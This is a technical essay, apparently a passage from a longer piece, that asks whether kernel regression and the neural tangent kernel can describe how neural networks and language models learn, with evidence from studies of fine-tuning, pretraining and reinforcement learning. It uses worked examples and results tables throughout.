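Suppose we choose the weights w of a linear readout by ridge regression on training inputs x₁, …, x_n. We can split w into a part that is a weighted sum of the training features φ(x₁), …, φ(x_n) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part changes no prediction on the training data but adds to the penalty, so the best w has none. It must therefore have the form α₁φ(x₁) + … + α_nφ(x_n), and the prediction for a new input is

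w·φ(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + α_nk(x_n, x).

The proof of step 3 makes no assumption about how φ works, so φ could be forty layers of a transformer, but it must stay fixed while we fit w. If we replace the squared error with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, the prediction still has this form, but the weights α are different and many exact results for regression no longer apply.

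Because step 3 holds for every φ, it can't be evidence about any particular network. For example, if φ(x) is a single number, the network's own output, then the network is linear in φ, but we have learned nothing about it. A kernel regression is informative as a proxy only if we can specify its kernel without knowing the answer, or if the kernel remains useful on new data or a new task.

### The tangent kernel

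The tangent kernel comes from asking how a network's output changes when its weights do. Let θ₀ be the list of all the weights before an update and Δ a small change to them. For a single output, such as the log-odds of one answer over another, the first-order expansion is

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ·∇f(x; θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The right-hand side can be a very complicated function of x, but it is linear in Δ. Apart from the starting output, it is a linear model with the feature map ∇f(x; θ₀), and the matching kernel is

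k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

Now suppose the network's output at a training input x₁ is too low by an error e. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights by Δ = ηe∇f(x₁; θ₀), where η is the learning rate. Putting this into the expansion shows that the output at any other input x changes by

ηe·k(x, x₁).

If k(x₁, x₁) = 4, k(x, x₁) = 1 and the error is 2, correcting the whole error at x₁ requires η × 2 × 4 = 2, so η = 1/4. The prediction at x then moves by 1/4 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. A network with two weights would give these values of k if its gradients were (2, 0) at x₁ and (0.5, 3) at x. The update adds 1 to the first weight, which raises the output by 2 at x₁ and by 0.5 at x. It does not change the second weight, even though the output at x is more sensitive to that weight.

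*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the same rule for classifiers, with an extra factor that converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. It also notes that the tangent kernel can change during training. If the kernel stays constant, which theorists call the lazy regime, many small updates add up to kernel regression on the network's initial errors. If it changes, no kernel computed at the start gives the right sum. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) notes that the first-order expansion often fails for networks of realistic width but works better in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task), where the weights move less.

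### Two kernels from the same network

The kernel in step 1 compares activations, while the tangent kernel compares gradients. To see how they are related, write the network as f(x) = v·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the last activation. The gradient with respect to v is φ(x), and the gradient with respect to b is 1. The remaining entries concern the earlier weights, which affect the output by changing φ. The tangent kernel is therefore

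φ(x)·φ(x′) + 1 + (a term from the gradients of φ, weighted by v).

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) proves this for classifiers with several outputs. The activation kernel plus 1 describes the effect of training only the readout, and the last term describes what training the earlier layers adds.

Two inputs can be alike under one kernel and unlike under the other. For example, let f(x) = v(x + w)², with v = 1 and w = 0. The activation is φ(x) = x², so the activation kernel is x²x′². The gradient with respect to (v, w) is (x², 2x), so the tangent kernel is x²x′² + 4xx′. The inputs 1 and −1 have identical activations, so their activation kernel is 1, the same as for 1 with itself, but their tangent kernel is −3.

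Suppose the output at x = 1 should be 2, but it is 1. If we correct it by training only v, the output at −1 also rises from 1 to 2. If we train both weights, the tangent kernel predicts that the output at −1 falls to 0.4. The new weights, v = 1.2 and w = 0.4, give 0.43 at −1, close to the prediction. At x = 1 they give 2.35 instead of 2 because the step is too large for a first-order expansion to be exact.

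Doubling v would leave the activation kernel unchanged and quadruple the last term. Tomihari and Sato use this to explain why training the readout alone before fine-tuning the whole model can help. Training the readout makes its weights larger, so the network can then correct its outputs with smaller changes to its features. The size of the readout weights therefore affects how lazy the later training is, and that size can change without changing any concept direction.

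### A constant kernel from linear concepts

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, do infer something about the gradient kernel from linear representations. Their aim is to steer a model with a few examples by calculating how one step of fine-tuning on them would change the activation Z for a new input x. By the same first-order reasoning as before, the change for N examples is

−(η/N)·[κ(x, x₁)g₁ + … + κ(x, x_N)g_N],

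where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation for example i, and κ is a tangent kernel for activations instead of outputs. Computing κ for every new input is expensive, so in one version of the method Sharma and Trivedi set it to 1 for every pair. They justify this with the linear representation hypothesis. If all the examples express one concept and the model encodes that concept along one direction, they argue, the gradients with respect to the weights should also point in nearly the same direction.

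"Constant" here means that the kernel has the same value for every pair of inputs. In the lazy regime, it means that each pair's value stays the same throughout training, though different pairs can have very different values. The two properties are almost unrelated. A kernel that equals 1 everywhere would make a very poor proxy model, because its feature map is the single number 1 and a regression using it predicts the same value for every input. In the steering formula, this kernel adds the same vector to every activation, which is ordinary steering.

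The inference also doesn't hold in general. In the example f(x) = v(x + w)², at w = 0, the inputs 1 and −1 have identical activations, but the derivatives of the activation with respect to w are 2 and −2. Inputs that share a concept may have well-aligned gradients in a language model, but finding out requires measuring them.

Sharma and Trivedi's own results are an indirect test. One version of their method avoids any assumption about κ by changing the weights slightly along the fine-tuning gradient and recording how the activation changes. For the chat version of Llama-2 7B, on seven behaviours with two possible answers per question, the accuracies they report for this version average 84%. Setting the kernel to 1 gives 63%, and using the inner product of the activations gives 55%, barely better than guessing. These figures are for examples that show both a desired and an undesired answer.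 With only desired answers and the base version of the model, setting the kernel to 1 did better than changing the weights, at 70% against 59%. Sharma and Trivedi name the crude kernel as a limitation. The weak result with activations matters more for the main argument, because it suggests that the activation kernel is a poor substitute for the tangent kernel. It isn't conclusive, since steering can fail for other reasons.

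### Features that training has already changed

Step 4 is hardest to defend for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In the earlier example, a small network develops an internal unit for x². If we take that unit as φ, kernel regression needs only one noise-free example, such as x = 1 and y = 1, to find the right weight and predict x² everywhere. This shows how quickly a new readout can learn from the finished feature, but not how many examples the network needed to develop the feature, which is usually what people who study learning want to know.

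Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show that linear structure can result from changes in the activation kernel. They solved the training of a small linear network exactly, for objects with two yes-or-no properties, shape and colour. They measured linearity as the cosine between the step from circle to square among red objects and the same step among blue ones. A cosine of 1 means that shape has the same direction regardless of colour. This cosine depends only on the activation kernel, so it could not improve if the kernel stayed fixed.

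Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour, relative to the strength of shape alone. The cosine is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). Yang and colleagues prove that at the end of training it equals

(1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)),

where ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y the targets. With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, the inputs have a cosine of 0.6, and training ends at 0.82. If the targets have no interaction at all, training ends at a cosine of exactly 1. The size of the initial weights controls the highest cosine that the network reaches along the way.

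The exact solution assumes that the readout is always optimal for the current features, which real training doesn't guarantee. Still, in an image network that Yang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, the cosine also changed during training, though not steadily, and levelled off well below 1. Clean concept directions in a trained model are therefore some evidence against a fixed activation kernel during pretraining, but they are compatible with a nearly fixed kernel during fine-tuning, when the directions already exist.

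Syla and Li are unusually clear about this gap in their lecture notes. The low-rank structure in the outputs is absent in an untrained model and emerges during pretraining, so they can't assume it for the whole of training. To reason about fine-tuning, they add a separate working hypothesis that the vectors ψ(p, r) barely change and are roughly the same in different models. A conference paper, also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offers some support for the assumption that the vectors are similar across models. Its method selected subsets of ordinary training data that taught models an unrelated habit, such as replying in another language, and the same subset worked on models with different architectures.

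### Three reasons for studying linear heads

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defend linear models without relying on concept directions. They study what happens when a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In their theory, each model has a fixed function h that turns an input into a vector, and fine-tuning only fits a linear function (a "head") on top. The kernel is the table of inner products h(x_i)·h(x_j). They give three reasons for this choice:

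- People often train a linear head on the fixed representations of a large model, for instance when they use a linear probe.
- Fine-tuning a language model largely takes place in the lazy regime, where a linear model on the gradients describes it.
- Their theory's insights also held in experiments in which they fine-tuned entire language models.

The theory is exactly right for trained linear heads, because their features are fixed. This does not show whether the theory also holds for behaviour that a model learned by changing all its weights.

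The lazy-regime argument covers more behaviour, but it uses gradients as features instead of activations. A gradient has one entry for each of the model's billions of weights, while an activation has a few thousand entries, and the two kernels can differ, as in the earlier example with inputs 1 and −1. Good evidence that fine-tuning is lazy would support regression on gradients, whether or not the model represented truth or sentiment as a direction.

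Xue and colleagues take this reason from earlier work on fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) uses a small linear network to show why fine-tuning might be lazy when pretraining isn't. A simpler version has two weights and the output f(x) = w·u·x. With w = u = x = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 2 changes the output by 0.4 to first order, plus a second-order change of 0.04 because both weights move at once. With an error of 0.2, the changes are 0.04 and 0.0004. The second-order change, which the tangent kernel ignores, falls from 10% of the first-order change to 1%. A pretrained model with a suitable prompt already gives reasonable answers, so its errors start small.

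Later papers qualify the result. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) says it holds under specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that the tangent kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps roughly the same direction. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes the linear approximation more reliable by adding a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values.

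The third reason is that the theory works in experiments. Step 4 needs this kind of evidence, which could be good even if steps 1 and 2 were false. Some people study kernel regression on similar grounds. *Rundown of "Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from only Raw Data Statistics"* treats language models as too complicated to start with and looks for the simplest system that shows the key phenomena, much as early molecular biologists studied viruses that infect bacteria. Such a system is useful if it reproduces the phenomena, regardless of how a language model's activations are structured.

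### "Secretly (almost) linear"

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is a popular statement of the linear view. Millidge calls it "pretty speculative" and relies on a long list of circumstantial evidence. For example, linear probes work, erasing a linear subspace often removes a concept, and averaging the weights of different models can produce a model that still works.

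These observations concern different kinds of linearity. Probes and concept erasure provide evidence about activations. Weight averaging fits better with the tangent kernel view, in which the output is linear in the weights, so a model with averaged weights gives the average of the original models' outputs. One reader asked in the comments which kind he meant, and another proposed checking whether doubling a network's input doubles its output.

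Millidge replied that the mapping from input to output is clearly not linear. If it were, according to a footnote to the post, a network would amount to a linear regression. He has in mind a non-linear encoder that turns the input into a vector z, and a non-linear decoder that turns z into the output. In between, adding or scaling vectors should add or scale meaningful features. He guesses that networks are "90% linear" in their features and calls the number completely uncalibrated.

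This is a version of claim A, but it doesn't include step 2 because the decoder is non-linear. If it is true, people could monitor and control models with simple tools. Only one of his six possible explanations for the linearity resembles claim B. He suggests that larger networks move less from their random initial weights, so a first-order expansion describes them better, and that they may inherit simple linear representations from those weights.

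That explanation has trouble accounting for word vectors, the original example of linear concepts. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) compared two theoretical limits of very wide networks on word analogies, and the limit in which features can change did far better than the one with a fixed tangent kernel. In a network with one hidden layer, the fixed-kernel limit leaves the word vectors at their random initial values, so they never learn how words like "king" and "queen" are related. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) replies that hidden neurons may be the wrong place to look for features in this limit, because a vast number of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. But researchers who probe activations are looking at those neurons. Millidge conceded in the comments that the tangent-kernel explanation is bad in its specifics, though he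 still finds it useful at a coarse level.

### Many small regressions

Dmitry Vaintrob comes closer to making the full argument in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*. He starts from the observation that linear regression reproduces some broad patterns in how networks learn, such as how error falls as models and datasets grow, at least for fairly shallow networks. To explain this, he makes four assumptions:

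- *Low-dimensional features.* At least locally, the network's working splits into many features, each in its own linear subspace with few dimensions, and the network then processes them separately or in small groups, usually in a non-linear way.
- *Smooth data.* Within such a subspace, the data lie on something like a smooth surface, which looks flat from close up.
- *A locally linear signal.* In a small region, a linear function can approximate what the network has to learn.
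- *Local updates.* Many weight updates noticeably affect only a small cluster of similar inputs, as when a model learns to continue "Barack" with "Obama".

Together, these assumptions imply that many updates amount to linear regression on nearby points of a nearly flat surface. The assumptions allow circular representations, because the subspaces can have more than one dimension. On a circle of radius 1, a 10-degree arc deviates from a straight line by only 0.004.

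The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that the features are low-dimensional. Two random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions are almost always about 1.41 apart, so hardly any data point has neighbours close enough for "local" to mean anything. If a thousand random points lie on a circle, by contrast, neighbouring points are on average about a third of a degree apart. Vaintrob adds that the features needn't be linear, because any low-dimensional map that brings similar inputs together would do. His argument therefore uses linear representations as one convenient way to get few dimensions.

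An update at x₁ changes the output at x by a fraction of the correction. In terms of the tangent kernel k, this fraction is k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁), which was 1/4 in the earlier example. If updates are local, it is close to zero for most inputs. Under Sharma and Trivedi's all-ones kernel, the corresponding fraction is 1 for every input that expresses the concept. Both assumptions could be right about different updates, since Vaintrob expects some learning to be more diffuse, but a proxy model can't make both assumptions about every update.

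Vaintrob calls the idea a "hot take" and is much more confident in the four assumptions than in the conclusion. He expects that a collection of regressions, some for broad regions of the data and some for narrow ones, would describe a network better than a single regression. He also expects researchers to find a mixture of linear and non-linear learning at every scale, but this prediction is hard to refute because almost any result would count as a mixture. Researchers could run a sharper test by fixing the regions in advance and checking whether a separate regression in each one predicts how the network's errors there shrink with more data.

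## Whether a fixed kernel can describe how models learn

Kernel regression can stand in for a training run only if the kernel stays nearly the same throughout. The main objection to claim B is that a fixed kernel leaves out most of what happens in pretraining. A network with random weights has no useful features for grammar, geography or arithmetic, so it has to learn them. Regression with a fixed kernel cannot learn features, because fitting the data does not change its feature map.

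### The cost of not learning features

Suppose each input has 1,000 entries and the target is the square of one weighted sum of them, (w·x)². A learner that searches for the direction w must find 1,000 numbers. Regression with the kernel (x·x′)² treats all directions alike and fits a weight for each of the 500,500 products of pairs of entries. Noise-free data from 10,000 examples determine at most 10,000 combinations of those weights, or about 2%. A ridge penalty sets the other combinations to zero, so the regression misses most of what distinguishes w from other directions.

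The same weakness affects the tangent kernel, whose features are the gradients of a network's output with respect to its weights. According to *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022), theorists have shown that this kernel, in its standard infinite-width form, does no better than a polynomial kernel and cannot adapt to a target that depends on only a few directions. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if the kernel is fixed, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects what it learns, and that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

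Measurements of language-model pretraining support the objection. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models of up to 4.5 billion weights with six optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. When two optimizers saw the same data in the same order, one model's loss exceeded the other's by roughly the same amount on every part of the validation text. The weights and hidden states had moved far from their starting values and differed greatly between optimizers, which is evidence against explaining this regularity by a shared, nearly fixed kernel. Zhang and colleagues proved that the regularity arises in a simplified model that is quadratic in its weights. Pretraining may therefore still have a simple theory, but probably not one with a fixed kernel.

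### How tangent kernels change during training

The best-known measurements of the kernel itself come from image classifiers. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet20 on small photographs for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. At various points they replaced the network with its first-order expansion in the weights and trained only that, to measure how good the tangent kernel was at that point. The kernel taken after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of the kernel taken at the start. The kernel taken after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15–45% of training, did as well as the fully trained network.

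Fort and colleagues measured how fast the kernel changed by tabulating its values for many pairs of images at different times and calculating 1 minus the cosine between the tables. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, constant rate. The real network beat its linear version during the first few epochs, even with very small learning rates, which should favour the linear approximation.

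Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly errors fall as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and, for the network and several of its kernels, fitted an exponent β such that the error on n training examples is proportional to n^(−β). A larger β means the error falls faster as n grows. The last column of the table is calculated from β.

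| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Tangent kernel, infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Tangent kernel, before training | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Tangent kernel, after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | about 1,300 times |

The last row is the strongest evidence against a fixed kernel. Training had made this kernel more accurate, but it improved even more slowly with additional data than the untrained one. Vyas and colleagues also found that a kernel taken from a network trained on n images, and fitted to the same n images, performs about as well as the network. The change in the kernel therefore accounts for the network's advantage, but the kernel changes with n, and no single kernel reproduces the network's whole learning curve.

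The kernel theory is exact only at infinite width, but the narrowness of real networks does not seem to explain their mismatch with it. β hardly changed between widths of 16 and 1,024 (0.276 and 0.279). With a fixed amount of data, very wide networks did become more like the infinite-width kernel, but their performance got worse as they did.

The two papers disagree about whether the kernel stabilizes. Vyas and colleagues measured how well the current kernel could fit the task and plotted its error on logarithmic scales. The error barely changed for the first half epoch, then fell along a straight line until late in training, with no sign of a slower phase. They consider this compatible with the earlier data. If an error halves with every tenfold increase in training time, it falls by the same factor between epochs 1 and 10 as between epochs 10 and 100. On linear scales, that looks like a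 fast phase followed by a slow one.

These results are for image classifiers, and similar learning curves for the tangent kernels of large language models would be stronger evidence. There is little theoretical reason to expect those curves to look very different. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) argues that even simplified attention stays outside the lazy regime in any network of realistic width. It notes that this matters for methods that estimate which training examples influenced a model's answer, since many of them assume a nearly constant kernel.

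### Fine-tuning with a few examples

The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, where most of the features already exist. Fort and colleagues did a small version of this when they let the network learn features before freezing its kernel.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanked-out words. The researchers turned 14 classification tasks into blanks. For a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They either fine-tuned all the weights on 16 or 64 examples per class or left the model alone and ran kernel regression with its tangent kernel. With 64 examples and ordinary gradient descent, the average test accuracies included:

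| Task | Fine-tuning | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| The same, with image captions (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
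| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

A good score shows only that the gradients contain enough information to solve the task. To find out whether fine-tuning behaved like kernel regression, Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the first-order expansion described the fine-tuned model and whether the kernel stayed the same. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently, but the thresholds were generous. The expansion had to reproduce only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's values could change by up to twice their original size on average.

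The prompt mattered a great deal. On six tasks, the researchers also fine-tuned without a fill-in-the-blank prompt, by adding a new output layer. The kernel then fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points with a prompt. This fits the earlier explanation that a suitable prompt makes the model's initial errors small. The five tasks that consistently failed the test had poor prompts. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, and in MNLI and SNLI the word "Maybe" between two sentences produced ungrammatical text.

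However, small initial errors cannot be the whole explanation. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was already much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did badly, but close to chance on RTE, where the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour on these sentence-pair tasks a deeper mystery.

Another complication is that most people train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient. Early in training, its updates depend roughly on the sign of each entry, so the matching kernel is

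k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)).

With the earlier gradients (2, 0) and (0.5, 3), training on the first input changes the output on the second in proportion to (0.5, 3)·(1, 0) = 0.5, but training on the second changes the output on the first in proportion to (2, 0)·(1, 1) = 2. Standard results about kernel regression do not apply directly, because they assume a kernel that gives the same value both ways. Malladi and colleagues cite separate work showing that no kernel describes the later stages of training with Adam when each update uses many examples.

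### A penalty that keeps training close to linear

If fine-tuning isn't always lazy, one can try to make it so. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, by Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights. Let E be the size of the model's initial errors on the training data and L a limit on how fast its outputs can change as the weights move. For squared error and very small steps, Afzal and colleagues prove that after training time t

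‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

Without the penalty, the right-hand side becomes 2LEt, which grows as long as training continues. With the penalty, the distance never exceeds 2LE/λ. For example, if L = E = 1, the bound at t = 10 is 20 without a penalty and 2 with λ = 1.

The paper then bounds how much the fine-tuned model's outputs can differ from those of its linearized version. The proof assumes that the gradients change smoothly within a distance r of the pretrained weights. If λ is at least 2LE/r, the weights never leave this region and the bound holds at all times. Without a penalty, it holds only until t = r/(2LE). Even with the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t, so it is weak for long runs.

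To measure the effect, Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. The divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the fine-tuned and linearized models give the same probabilities.

| Task | λ | Distance moved by the weights | Divergence from linearized model | Accuracy |
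|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty barely reduced accuracy, but it also made training only slightly more linear, even though the weights moved much less. On SST-2, λ = 10 reduced the movement of the weights by 87% but the divergence by only 20%, and penalties of 1 or less did not reduce the divergence at all. A short distance in weight space is therefore poor evidence that training was linear.

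Afzal and colleagues also propose predicting how well fine-tuning will go from the tangent kernel alone, using the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. The ratio separates easy tasks from hard ones to some extent, but it is much less useful for choosing which weights to train on a given task. On IMDb film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,900 depending on which weights were trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%.

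### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Measurements on larger models suggest that fine-tuning is sometimes lazy and sometimes not. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* reports that the average weight drift stayed below 0.011 in every part of LLaMA-3-8B during fine-tuning. The paper treats this as confirming that the fine-tuning was lazy, but the SST-2 result suggests that small weight changes alone don't show that training is lazy.

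In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison using published models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Four were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Two were trained by supervised fine-tuning on example solutions. For each model, the researchers took the first-order expansion around the model it started from, evaluated that expansion at the final weights, and measured the KL divergence between it and the real model.

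The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the reinforcement-learning models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for the supervised ones. A divergence of 12.7 means that the linearized model typically gives the real model's next token a probability more than 300,000 times too small. For the supervised models, the linear approximation was worse than guessing uniformly from the roughly 150,000 tokens in their vocabulary, which would give a divergence of at most 11.9.

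This is consistent with the results on RoBERTa, where supervised fine-tuning was often close to linear. Those runs used a few dozen or a few hundred examples, whereas the supervised runs here taught models to write long chains of reasoning. The amount of change probably matters more than the training method. For the same reason, the small divergences after reinforcement learning are weaker evidence of linearity than they seem, because a model that has barely changed is close to both its linearized version and its starting point. Better evidence comes from a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in which the tangent kernel's values changed little during reinforcement learning and much more during supervised fine-tuning.

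Nguyen and colleagues argue that lazy training explains why reinforcement learning helps most on problems that a model can already solve. They use a measure of how well a kernel suits a set of labels,

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖·‖y‖²),

where K is the table of kernel values, y is the list of labels, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Suppose two examples have a similarity of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other. If both labels are 1, correcting one example also helps the other, and the alignment is 0.95. If the labels are 1 and −1, each correction partly undoes the other, and the alignment is 0.32. In experiments on handwritten digits, the researchers made some digits rare during pretraining. The rarer they were, the lower the alignment on them and the longer reinforcement learning took to master them.

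As a language model trained only on hard mathematics problems, the linear approximation began to fail. Over the same period, the model solved a growing share of the problems that the original model had never solved in 128 attempts, but forgot how to solve some easier ones. This would be expected if new abilities require new features, although longer training could have independently caused both the approximation's failure and the change in which problems the model could solve.

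The tangent kernel can be informative even when it changes. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) recalculates it at every step and, as in the earlier formula for classifiers, splits it into the activation kernel and a term from the gradients of the activations. Suppose an update rewards a token in one context. If the activations in a second context have a positive inner product with those in the first, the activation part of the update also raises that token more than any other in the second context. Activations from different samples had an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with no negative values. Rewarding tokens that are already likely would therefore make a model more confident almost everywhere, which could explain why its answers become less varied. This argument assumes small steps but doesn't require a fixed kernel.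 It describes only one step at a time, so predicting the end of a long run would require recalculating the kernel along the way.

### Kernels that learn their features

Another reply to the objection accepts that features must change and lets the kernel change with them. The recursive feature machine, or RFM, does this by alternating between kernel regression and an adjustment of the kernel. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use the kernel

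k(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / ℓ),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix M determines which directions count towards the distance. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit a kernel regression f to the training data.
3. At every training point, calculate the gradient g of f with respect to the *input*. Its entries show how much the prediction would change if each entry of the input changed.
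4. Replace M with the average of ggᵀ over the training points, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose the target depends only on the first of two inputs, but noise makes the first regression depend slightly on the second input too. At two training points, its gradients are (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5). The average of ggᵀ is a matrix with 4 and 0.25 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Under the new kernel, a unit step along the first input has length √4 = 2, and a unit step along the second has length √0.25 = 0.5. Differences in the second input will therefore have little effect on the next regression, so it needs fewer examples to learn how the target depends on the first. The fixed quadratic kernel lacked this kind of adaptation.

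Beaglehole and colleagues used RFMs to find concepts in language models. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each labelled prompt and trained a separate RFM at each layer. They used the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which M is largest, as the concept vector. To detect the concept, they measured how far an activation lies along one or more such vectors at every layer and gave these numbers to a final classifier. They also used the vectors to steer the model at every layer at once.

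As few as 64 labelled prompts were enough for some concepts. The vectors could steer models towards particular human languages, programming languages or Shakespearean English, and adding two vectors together could combine concepts. On four tests of hallucination detection with Llama 3.1 8B, the best method that included an RFM compared with the best purely linear one as follows:

| Test | Best with an RFM | Best with linear or logistic regression only |
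|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| HaluEval, general | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% |

The RFM did better in every comparison, but the two larger margins are well within the reported uncertainty of 4 to 5 percentage points. It could have used curved boundaries but gained little from them, so the results are modest evidence for claim A. They are less informative about claim B, because the RFM learned which directions in a finished model's activations matter for a concept, not how the model came to have those directions. To serve as a proxy for pretraining, the RFM would have to learn from text and improve with more data at about the same rate as a language model. It would also be harder to analyse than ordinary kernel regression, because its kernel depends on the training data.

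### Features in the tangent kernel's spectrum

Changes in a tangent kernel can show what a network has learned. The two examples from earlier each have a similarity of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other, so their table of kernel values has two eigenvectors, (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1. In kernel regression by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2, each step multiplies errors of the form (1, 1) by 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 and errors of the form (1, −1) by 0.8. After three steps, 6% of the first kind of error remains and 51% of the second. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are therefore the patterns the network can currently learn fastest, and with many inputs they may correspond to recognisable features.

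Modular addition is a good test case because researchers know which features to expect. In addition modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2, just as four days after day 5 of one week is day 2 of the next. Small networks often solve this task with Fourier features, which are cosines and sines such as cos(2πn/7). Larger models use the same kind of coordinates when they represent weekdays and sums as circles. The small networks often learn the task by grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new ones right only much later.

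*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports that Lin (2025) found that the leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel line up with groups of Fourier features in trained networks, including transformers. This alignment changed as the networks grokked. The tangent kernel can therefore reveal a feature without a probe or a choice of layer. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* also distinguishes whether the kernel has moved from its starting point from whether it has gained anything useful for the task, because a kernel can change a lot without improving.

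So far this works as a check on features that researchers already understand. In a language model, an eigenvector would be a list of numbers, one for each text in a sample, and someone would still have to work out what the texts with high values have in common. People face the same difficulty with sparse autoencoder features.

### How to tell whether a training run is lazy

An eigenvalue calculation also shows why a high similarity between kernels can mislead. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* reports that the tangent kernels at individual token positions in LLaMA-3-8B kept an alignment above 0.95 during fine-tuning, with a median of 0.98, where 1 means no change apart from overall size. It also reports that the sum of such a kernel's eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest eigenvalue in the models it tested. A kernel with one eigenvalue of 1 and fifty of 0.01 has a ratio of 1.5.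 If training replaced the eigenvectors for all fifty smaller eigenvalues with entirely new ones, the cosine between the old and new kernels would still be 0.995, even though any newly learned features might be among those fifty.

A better test compares predictions. Before training starts, save the weights and set aside some inputs. Then train the model as usual, and separately train its first-order expansion around the saved weights on the same data, in the same order and with the same optimizer. If f₀, f and f_lin are the outputs on the reserved inputs of the original model, the trained model and the trained expansion, calculate

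‖f − f_lin‖ / ‖f − f₀‖.

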